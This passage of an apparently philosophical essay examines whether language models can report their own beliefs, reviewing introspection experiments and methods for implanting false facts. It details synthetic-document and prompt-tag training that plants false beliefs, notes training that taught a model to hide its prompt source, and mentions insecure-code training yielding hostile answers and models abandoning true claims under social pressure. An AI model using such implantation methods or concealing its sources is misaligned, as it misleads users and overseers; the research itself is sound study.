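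The main evidence for the idea that models describe a typical assistant comes from *Strangers to Themselves*. It asked nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Predictions from a bare description of the situation had almost no predictive value. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to +0.24. But the correlation with its behaviour was +0.28 when it was asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", and +0.35 for the average of what the other models predicted about themselves.

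The last figure slightly overstates how well other models predict, because averaging several rough predictions usually improves them. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit other models' behaviour. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25 respectively. Models also had no special ability to interpret their own past behaviour. When a model saw its own record on related questions, its predictions reached +0.19, while an outside model that saw the same record reached +0.28. One result is weak evidence for self-knowledge. After removing what the models' shared behaviour could explain, a model's predictions from the test questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with what it did.

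These predictions were about rates over many situations, which are harder to know than a belief about Canberra. The paper suggests that no single run of the network represents such a rate, whereas a run does represent the answer it is about to produce. So the results are a strong reason to distrust a model that says it wouldn't lie under pressure, but a weaker reason to think that a model's reports of ordinary factual beliefs describe assistants in general.

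A model may at least have private information about itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from internal activity whether a model would answer a question correctly. A model's own activity generally predicted this no better than another model's. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's activity could also predict whether another would be right. On the questions where they differed, the model's own activity was about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. Some information about what a model can recall is therefore specific to that model, but Ashuach and colleagues extracted it with classifiers and didn't ask the models to report it.

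### Altering a model from the inside

A tester can examine this more directly by changing the network's internal activity, keeping the text the same, and seeing whether the self-report changes. The best evidence for privileged access comes from such experiments. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's activity when someone asked it about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Adding the difference to the network during a new conversation makes the model process "bread" even though the word isn't in the text. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts this way and asked whether it noticed one.

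With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own words. The injections also didn't make the model say "Yes" more often to unrelated questions. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so neither a rule about assertions nor a picture of the typical assistant can explain the result.

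In an experiment similar to the planted answer described above, Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, wrote an unrelated word as the model's reply, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. It was more likely to say the word was intended if Lindsey had injected that word into its internal activity while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the word after the planted reply had no such effect. The model evidently checked the reply against its earlier internal activity, not just against the conversation.

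Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models in such experiments detect only that something is odd. They added trials that left the network unchanged but put sentences like "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B often labelled these trials as injections too, which could be reasonable if neither option fits. But when Singh and colleagues added a third option for altered text, Llama performed near chance, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

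They couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders can't access those networks. Opus 4.1 also had to name the injected concept, which a general anomaly detector couldn't do. Yet Lindsey thinks naming is the easier part, since an injected concept tends to come up in whatever the model says next. The simplest explanation Lindsey considers is also an anomaly detector, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether detecting an anomaly in one's own activity should be called "introspection".

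Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test concerning beliefs, in which models read prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as one presenting Rome as the capital of France. After seeing some examples, the models had to predict which of three levels matched the measured strength of each answer in their network's activity. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the answer learned in training. A simple classifier that had only the network's initial encodings of the two names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The models could therefore have done this well without using the internal state they were supposed to be reporting.

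In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that a model may need little self-knowledge to report correctly on its own activity. They altered the model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. With the best settings, OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But a simple classifier could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, because the alteration leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself. A model that learns to detect that trace has learned something about its own activity, but it may not be able to report anything else about it.

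A self-report can also depend on an internal state that the question has just changed. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, and tracked the same states with probes. Asking for a rating typically moved the probe reading by about three standard deviations. The ratings fitted the readings taken after the question much better than those taken before it. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. Beliefs about capitals are probably steadier than a model's "mood", but a tester can't assume that a belief question leaves the model's internal state unchanged.

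The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and there is even less evidence of it for beliefs. Lindsey injected concepts such as "bread", not propositions such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and left propositions to future work. Lindsey also tested only Claude models from 2025 and earlier, so newer models may do better.

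### Which of these models is George?

George, Shoemaker's self-blind man, can answer a question about his beliefs about the weather by considering the weather, even if he hasn't said anything about it yet. A model that follows only the learned rule can't do this; it can only avoid contradicting what it has already said. It learns about its beliefs by reading its own assertions, as anyone else in the conversation could, and it would draw the same conclusion about another speaker who had said the same thing. If it has beliefs and the concept of belief, it is self-blind in Shoemaker's sense. But his argument needs a self-blind agent that can't be detected, and a new conversation or a planted answer would reveal that the model is self-blind.

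A model whose answers match may not have the concept of belief. George works out what is wrong with Moorean sentences from what belief and assertion are. The models in Zheng and colleagues' study mostly seemed to recall that the sentences are wrong, and many couldn't reconcile this with their own account of what Robin would say. A model that knows only which sentences to avoid lacks part of what makes George interesting, so its matching answers are little evidence about whether a rational agent could be self-blind.

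A model that reports its beliefs by predicting what a typical assistant would say is self-blind in much the same way, again assuming that it has beliefs and the concept of belief. It knows its own beliefs only as well as it knows those of other assistants, so it misreports its own when they are unusual.

If the model answers twice, however, it has self-knowledge by another route, at least if Byrne is right, because considering whether p is true reveals the model's own belief and nobody else's. The model must also understand that the question is about itself. If it gives the same answer when asked what James believes, it has only confused two questions. Singh and colleagues wouldn't count answering twice as introspection in their strong sense, which requires a separate process that represents the system's own computations. But they allow that self-knowledge can come from elsewhere, and Kind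 similarly distinguished self-knowledge from introspective awareness in reply to Shoemaker.

Matching answers can't show whether a model has privileged access to its beliefs or is answering the first-order question twice. Either way, it would say "Yes" and "Yes" about Canberra, in one conversation or two, and its answers would still match when its view was unusual. Shoemaker thought that if George behaved in every way like someone with self-knowledge, it would be a mistake to insist that he lacked it. With a language model, a tester can also examine the network. One could ask the model, without letting it reason in writing, whether it remembered that 1,517 = 37 × 41 or had just worked it out, and compare its reply with what happened in the network. The model couldn't answer that question by doing the arithmetic again.

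## Changing a belief and checking whether the self-report follows

A model could learn from atlases to answer that Canberra is Australia's capital, and learn to say that it believes this from examples of assistants talking about themselves. Both answers would be correct, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the self-report doesn't depend on the belief. A tester can check this by changing the belief without directly changing how the model talks about its beliefs, then asking again. If the self-report depends on the belief, it should change too.

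Changing a model's belief gives it a view that other assistants don't share, so a model that only reports what a typical assistant believes will keep reporting the old belief. The test still can't distinguish a model with privileged access to its beliefs from one that produces its self-report by answering the first-order question again, because both would report the new belief.

### The procedure

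A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Collect false claims that the model rejects, and choose at random which ones to implant.
2. Ask both questions about every claim, many times and in separate conversations. Also set a task whose result depends on the claim.
3. Implant the chosen claims, using material that never mentions what the model or any other AI believes.
4. Repeat the questions and tasks for all the claims, including the untouched ones.

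One suitable false claim is that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022. They rejected the amendment that would have done so. The task could be to write a timeline of state votes on abortion.

The tester also needs untouched claims that the model accepts, as this invented example shows. The figures are the share of "Yes" answers:

| Claims | "Is it true?", before | "Is it true?", after | "Do you believe?", before | "Do you believe?", after |
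|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted | 2% | 92% | 2% | 74% |
| Untouched, accepted | 98% | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| Untouched, rejected | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The training also made the model more reluctant to claim beliefs it already had, so the gap between 92% and 74% does not by itself show a specific failure to report the new ones. The ratio of self-reports to first-order answers is now 74 / 92 ≈ 0.80 for the implanted claims and 80 / 98 ≈ 0.82 for the accepted ones, so the model reports its new beliefs about as readily as its old ones.

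### Training on documents about a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they started from a description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, averaging about 500 tokens each. They trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive system prompts and a method that edits the network's weights directly.

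Some tasks tested whether the models would use an implanted fact when the task depended on it but didn't mention it. One false fact was that bakers recommend 450°F for cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F. The tasks for it included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The trained and prompted models often relied on the implanted facts, except for the most obviously false ones. The edited models mostly didn't rely on them.

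The trained models kept to the false claims under pressure better than the prompted ones did. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught." In the example given, the trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that it had failed. Trained models also kept to most of the facts they had been taught through a four-turn debate with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

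How well the training worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | Held up, but the original model often found the claim plausible already |
| Earlier event | Kansas voters passed the amendment | Held up under scrutiny |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but a probe could tell it from real knowledge |
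| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed under scrutiny |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A self-report can't match a belief that changes with the task. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would probably be a poor choice for the same reason. Events after the training data ends are also unsuitable, because the model may have no contrary view to change and because the original model declined to answer about half the time, and the trained one about 20%. False versions of earlier events are therefore the best candidates. A tester can screen them in advance using the probability that the original model gives to the false option, which predicted fairly well whether training would succeed (r² was near 0.6 on most measures).

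Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the facts. They trained a model on conversations that included an instruction saying the facts were false but telling it to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer affirmed the facts. By contrast, putting a notice at the top of every training document that its contents were false weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods. Ordinary document training therefore seems to do more than teach a model to pretend.

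The probe results mostly agree. A standard truth probe generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, failed to detect all the events after the training data ended and three of the five earlier ones. It detected most of the other implanted claims, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have been responding to the synthetic documents' unusually frequent use of words like "surprising".

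These tests used first-order questions and tasks, so they don't show whether a model would say "Yes" to "Do you believe that Kansas voters passed the amendment?" The instruction to answer according to what it "actually" believes mentions belief, but the question that followed was still about Kansas. Slocum and colleagues also asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, and the models often named the implanted fact. They may have been reporting a belief, or the fact may have come up easily because the documents had described it as surprising. When told that they had recently been trained on some information and asked to identify it, models named the implanted fact about equally often whether the information was described as true or false. A paired test avoids this problem by stating the claim in the question and also asking about its opposite.

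### Putting a false fact in the prompt

Training a new model for every fact is slow. A tester can instead put the false fact in the system prompt, but ordinary models then tend to cite the prompt as their source or abandon the fact when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to adopt whatever fact appears in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag containing its fact, and then tested it with new false facts in the tag. A reply counted towards the "belief rate" only if the model relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in either its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

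The trained model still held to the false fact in 47% of conversations after a user had twice told it that it was wrong, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training, which rewarded replies that used the fact without naming its source, raised the trained model's rate to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this extra training may have taught the model to keep quiet about the prompt without changing what it believed.

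They also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted how many of the top ten words concerned falsehood, such as "false" or "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the tag, the average count was 0.53 for the original model and 0.01 for the trained one, about the same as after a true fact. Part of this drop may be a general weakening of the signal, because training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Another reason for caution is that a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, relied on the facts about 90% of the time after training, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without mentioning the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

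The study used first-order questions and tasks that depend on the fact. The conversations with the sceptical user, for example, began with questions about what the model knew about a statement and whether it was accurate. Adding the belief question would be especially informative. If the tag says that Apple was founded in 1995, a model that is only complying might answer "Yes, it was" to the first-order question and "No, I was told to assume it" to the belief question. The answers clash, but the self-report is accurate. The extra training penalises this kind of honesty, so a tester should use the version without it. The method's main advantage is that the tester can add the fact in one conversation and leave it out of the next without retraining the model.

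### Assigning a role

Giving a model a role can change many of its answers at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested them on claims that were accepted in the character's time but are now known to be false, such as that an ether carries light. A system prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The study also trained models on 300 answers written in character. It used a more thorough method too, character training, which teaches a model the character's outlook and trains it on self-descriptions written in the character's voice.

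For comparison, it included models trained on bad medical advice, which makes them misaligned in other areas too. Their false claims included denials of historical atrocities, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe reading (0 = false, 1 = true) | Stood by false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
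| Character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% |

Prompts and the shorter training therefore mainly changed the model's statements. When challenged, a model often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

The probe readings are better evidence of change than of belief. After the shorter training, the characters' false claims had an average reading of 0.43, but training had raised it by only 0.05. The probe must have rated these claims well above ordinary falsehoods before training, perhaps because they sound plausible. The paper acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Character training also changed how the network separates true statements from false ones, so the measured effects depend partly on the choice of probe. Claims with higher readings were more likely to be maintained when challenged, but the correlation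 was weak (+0.21).

The main tests presented a claim as something the model had said, then either asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked something whose answer depended on the claim. They asked neither of the paired questions, so whether the character's self-reports would match its first-order answers is untested. They probably would, since anyone playing Darwin would say that the ether exists and that he believes in it. This makes a role assigned by prompt a useful control, because it shows what a tester would see if both answers changed while the model's own view of the facts stayed much the same. Whether the character has beliefs of its own is a separate question.

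### Training on first-person reactions

The beliefs so far have been about the outside world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to change models' beliefs about themselves. They trained ten open models on sets of about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs, that the speaker is worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. At most 1.2% of the reactions in any set contained a word naming the belief.

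The researchers then described new situations and compared the probabilities the model assigned to six possible replies, one for each belief. They focused on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how to explain an event or what to do about it. The share of choices that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%. For general statements about the self, it rose by 19 to 32 points.

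The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones. So in any test of agreement, "I can't tell" might reflect a model's view of its own ability even when it has a belief about the subject.

It is less clear that the models acquired a belief about *themselves*. Their judgments about two other people, Sam and Jordan, changed by similar amounts. Wu and colleagues measured how much each model favoured a reply after the neutral prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from its score. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the shift from over 20 points to about 6, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Much of the shift may therefore be a general preference for certain replies.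 Such a preference doesn't easily explain the extra "I don't know" answers, since the phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions.

The study measured choices between first-person replies, and did not pair "Is it true that you are incapable?" with "Do you believe that you are incapable?" It also gave two models standard self-report questionnaires on topics such as self-esteem and loneliness. Their scores became more positive or negative as expected, but mostly didn't reveal which belief the training had instilled. First-person training also breaks the rule against directly training how the model talks about itself, so a changed self-report might be a direct product of the training.

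### Reading the four outcomes

After a tester tries to implant the false claim about Kansas, the model can give either its old answer or a new one to each question.

**Both answers change.** The model says that the amendment passed and that it believes this. Most likely its belief changed and the self-report depends on that belief, but the model could also be playing along. A real change is more likely if the model's timeline lists Kansas as a state that removed abortion rights and the model keeps to this when asked to drop any pretence. Its answer about what James believes can show whether it is treating every belief question as a question about Kansas.

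**Only the first-order answer changes.** The model says that the amendment passed but denies believing it. This may be a stock denial of having any beliefs, in which case the model will also deny believing that the amendment *failed*, and that Canberra is the capital. If it instead says it believes the amendment failed, it may be reporting what assistants usually believe, or it may have learned to repeat the new claim without accepting it. In the second case, the self-report is accurate and the first-order answer is misleading. The timeline should follow the new claim in the first case and the old fact in the second. A model with only moderate confidence in the new claim could also give this pair of answers, so the tester should ask how likely it is that the amendment passed.

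**Only the self-report changes.** The model says that the amendment failed but also says that it believes the amendment passed. The intervention may have changed how the model talks about itself, which is a particular risk with first-person training. If so, its self-reports about false claims that the intervention didn't target may have changed too. Or the belief may have changed, but something such as earlier training on how to discuss abortion keeps the first-order answer from changing. In that case, the timeline would follow the new claim, and the same intervention on an uncontroversial subject should change both answers.

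**If neither answer changes**, the intervention usually failed because the claim was too implausible or the training too brief. The tester can try more documents or a more plausible claim. If the timeline or a probe has changed, the model may be withholding its new view from both answers. Otherwise the result is not evidence about self-reports, but the two old answers still match and would raise pair agreement. The tester should report failed implants separately, and should use the timeline and the probe, not the self-reports, to decide which implants failed.

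## Whether the principle applies to a system without stable beliefs

Shoemaker's principle is about rational agents that have beliefs. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a small village had more than 400 people in 1950, but "No" when asked whether it believes this. If it would have guessed the other way in the next conversation, it may have had no belief about the village's population. In that case, its answers conflict, but it has not failed to recognize a belief of its own.

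Repeating the questions can rule out guessing for some propositions. A model that affirms p in 98% of conversations but reports believing it in only 5% isn't guessing on either question, so the inconsistency needs another explanation. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the model may have no belief to report. Ren and colleagues treat a model as having no belief when its answers to neutral questions conflict. But an answer that is steady under neutral questioning may still change when someone argues with the model, and people usually expect a belief to be more stable than that.

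### How easily a model's answers give way

The clearest case of a missing state comes from a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten numbers or ten named things and told them to pick one secretly. Another model then tried to identify the item with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so that the reply couldn't affect the game.

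The models changed their pick at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns when the list contained numbers and 23% when it contained named things. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 100% and 12%. Yet the check found no contradictions among GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers. The models kept to one item only when the conversation stated which it was. Otherwise, a model asked for its pick could name any item that fitted its answers so far, as it could if it had never picked one. The result doesn't carry over to beliefs about Canberra, because training can settle those but couldn't have determined which item a model picked.

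In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that training should have settled: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They then tried to talk eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors from February 2026, out of these claims. They appealed to friendship, questioned whether a system trained on text can know anything, and used the model's concessions and habits of argument against it, but never offered evidence about the claim itself. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed a false alternative or suspended judgement in any of five runs.

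Every one of the 16 models reversed its position at least once. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough for all of them. Some of the February models resisted those appeals and reversed only after arguments about knowledge or about how the models themselves were arguing. The study shows that these reversals can happen, but not how often, and nobody tested people with the same conversations. A model might also say that the Earth is flat just to humour the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but they couldn't exclude those where a model was pretending without saying so.

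The arguments about knowledge are especially relevant to self-reports. The user first got the model to admit that it didn't really know that the Earth is round and was only repeating a pattern in its training data, then argued that it had no right to keep making the claim. None of the models that gave way kept the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. This reverses the transparency method, in which a person goes from "The Earth is round" to "I believe that the Earth is round". The models went from a doubt about themselves to withdrawing a claim about the Earth. The answers to paired questions might have agreed throughout, with "Yes" and "Yes" at the start and "I can't tell" and "No" at the end. A model's paired answers can therefore agree closely within a conversation even if its beliefs are very unstable.

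Stability also comes in degrees. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a stable belief should survive alongside everything else the believer doesn't reject. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

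γ(P) = (number of x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X),

where X contains the other statements that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability that the model gives to anything it counts as believing. To estimate Pr(P | x), they run the sentence "Given x, P" through the network and apply a probe that distinguishes true, false and neither. If X contains 200 statements and the belief about Oslo stays above t for 176 of them, its stability is 176 / 200 = 0.88.

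Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for medical indications (the conditions a treatment is used for). The probability a model gave a statement explained, on its own, less than half of the variation in stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did.

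These figures depend on the probes. The threshold t can also be as low as about one third, which is a weak standard for belief. Still, the link with behaviour under challenge suggests the measure reflects something real. It also suggests whether a model has stable beliefs depends on the subject, so the principle could apply to its answers about cities but be doubtful for many of its answers about medicine.

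### What would count as a belief

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system according to how well those beliefs predict its behavior. Smolin and Wilder use a version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models do well by this standard, since a single credence predicts most of their answers about a case. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but they think it is still open whether models also have the robust dispositions to act that nearly every theory of belief requires.

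An interpretationist can easily explain a clash between a model's self-report and its first-order answers. If we can predict a model's travel advice, quiz answers and essays on Australian politics by assuming it believes Canberra is the capital, then one answer of "No, I don't believe that" hardly makes the assumption less useful. The best interpretation is that the model has the belief and misreports it, so self-blindness remains possible.

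Schwitzgebel's view leads to a different verdict. He identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions that includes saying one has the belief, and on his view fitting only part of the pattern amounts to partly believing. A model fits much of the pattern for the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital if it names Canberra when asked, relies on this in other answers and rarely contradicts it. (A person's pattern would also include feelings, such as surprise on reading that parliament sits in Sydney.) If the model nevertheless denies having the belief, it fits the pattern less well. The clash is then a reason to say that the model only partly believes the claim, rather than a sign that it is unaware of a belief it fully holds. "Do you believe that p?" may have no correct yes-or-no answer for such a model.

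Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of rationality do not apply to a language model trained only to continue text. Such a model is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but this kind of model's internal states only need to help predict the next token, whether or not they represent the world correctly. The training text is also full of contradictions, so reproducing it does not require coherence. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states a new function, which is to be true. They can then be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them.

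The simplest of these norms forbids believing both p and not-p. It doesn't directly forbid believing "p, and I don't believe that p", which is not a contradiction. But Williams showed that anyone who believes this sentence thereby has a false belief. So if a model's beliefs are supposed to be true, it should never believe such a Moorean sentence, and the standard of truth supports at least a weak version of the principle. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest that a speaker whose expressed certainty differs from their credence arguably breaks a norm of coherence, which comes close to requiring that stated confidence match stated probability.

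They acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true, which weakens the argument. The problem may be worse for self-reports. If a developer rewards "I don't have beliefs" without knowing whether it is true, then training has given that sentence a purpose other than stating what is true. The norms might then apply to what a model believes about Canberra but not to what it says about itself.

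### Which entity holds the belief

The principle concerns two answers from the same agent, but with a language model it isn't obvious what the agent is. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the trained network as a candidate because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. He rejects the physical computer because one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while each chip serves many users at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares Chalmers's virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still a single cart.

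Beckmann and Butlin think how networks process text supports tying the believer to a conversation. For each token it processes, the network stores lists of numbers that it can retrieve when processing later tokens. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to the 100 earlier tokens. These links can carry information that doesn't appear in the text. When someone asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the network represented "rabbit" before starting the line and kept that representation active while writing towards it.

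If the same network continues the conversation on another server, it rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript. A different model that took over after the words "His hunger" would build its own states and might plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains a succession of minds, whereas Chalmers counts a single believer, which he calls a thread.

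Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, a stable character with its own values and beliefs. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin propose that the training moved the model towards an "evil" persona that the network could already produce. They also cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the direction in a network's activity separating true claims from false ones depends on the persona. If so, a probe would detect what the persona accepts as true. This is difficult to reconcile with the role-playing study, where 300 answers in character barely changed the probe readings, so it is unclear how much the direction depends on the persona.

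Each candidate makes a different demand on the two answers, assuming that nothing else changes the belief between the questions:

| Who holds the belief | Both questions in one conversation | Each question in its own conversation | One conversation, with a new persona before the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Should match | Should match | Should match |
| The model in one conversation | Should match | Need not match | Should match |
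| A persona in one conversation | Should match | Need not match | Need not match |
| A persona wherever the network produces it | Should match | Should match if the persona is the same | Need not match |
| A single pass through the network, which produces one token | Need not match | Need not match | Need not match |

The principle could therefore hold within every conversation and still fail across conversations. If the believer exists only in one conversation, the main test of pair agreement compares two believers with the same training. They will agree on easy questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. If they give conflicting answers on a hard case, they may simply disagree, and neither need be wrong about what it believes.

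Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the conversation. For each of 30 cases in each domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers collected several estimates after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Estimates that followed one piece still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually not as well as they predicted decisions that followed the same piece. The network's weights and the text of the conversation both contribute to what a model believes, so neither of the table's first two rows describes the model perfectly.

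This affects how closely two numbers can be expected to match. Suppose that a model's estimates for a case have variance σ², and that a share ρ of it depends on the reasoning. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between two estimates is

√(2σ²) after different reasoning, and √(2σ²(1 − ρ)) after the same reasoning.

With σ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, these are 0.14 and 0.10. A model that treats "How likely is it that p?" and "How confident are you that p?" as the same question would still typically give answers 14 percentage points apart in separate conversations. Asking each question several times reveals this variation but can't show whether one agent is wavering or several agents disagree.

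### Whether anything lasts long enough to know itself

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that successive passes through the network are too weakly connected for anything to persist across a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism because it treats the character that users talk to as a projection of the users' own minds, with no mental states of its own. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova uses Birch's argument to reject machine introspection, on the grounds that introspection takes time and so requires a subject that lasts. Similarly, a fictional character's diary may be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist and so can't examine anything.

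Birch holds that successive passes share only the transcript and the similarity of the network's weights. The planned rhyme counts against this, because the network carried it forward without writing it down. The rhyme shows that a state can last long enough to guide a whole line of text, though it doesn't establish that there is a subject.

Zakharova has another argument, meant to work even if a subject could exist for a single pass. Shoemaker held that a person who feels hungry can't wonder whether it is they or someone else who is hungry. A model that infers its sampling temperature from a piece of text can be wrong about whose temperature it is, because the text might be another model's. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, still count the temperature estimate as a minimal case of introspection. They require only that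 a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Even this standard excludes some reports, such as Gemini's claim that it had read aloud, several times, a poem it wrote about elephants, which it had no way of doing.

Zakharova's objection works against a model that finds out what it believes by rereading its own assertions, but it is weaker against a model that answers the first-order question again. If the same subject concludes that Canberra is the capital and then infers "I believe that Canberra is the capital", the belief is that subject's own.

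Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, defend machine introspection against five objections, including that reinforcement learning distorts what models say about themselves and that models themselves deny having inner experience. The denials are poor evidence, because relying on them means assuming that models can report on themselves accurately. Cappelen and Dever also propose that models may turn out to be better at introspection than people. Experiments such as those in *Strangers to Themselves* give little support to this proposal.

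### "Canberra is the capital, but I have no beliefs"

Some models affirm a claim and add that they have no beliefs. These statements imply "Canberra is the capital, and I don't believe that it is", which has the form of Moore's example about going to the pictures. But if the model has no beliefs, the whole statement is true and the model doesn't believe any of it, so it doesn't hold a Moorean belief. If the model does believe that Canberra is the capital, the disclaimer is false.

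The statement may be absurd to say even when no Moorean belief is involved. But listeners who don't know whether a machine has beliefs can't rely on Moore's regularity about human speakers, so they may find its disclaimer informative, even though the same words would be bizarre coming from a person.

Or perhaps the model isn't asserting anything. Suppose an airport's computer announces that a flight will leave from gate 6 and adds that computers have no beliefs. This is odd but not absurd, because nobody took the announcement to express the computer's belief. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models can't make assertions, because asserting requires the ability to cooperate with a listener, which involves a kind of respect for the listener's goals. On this view, we owe respect to anyone who shows us that respect in a conversation. We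 don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us.

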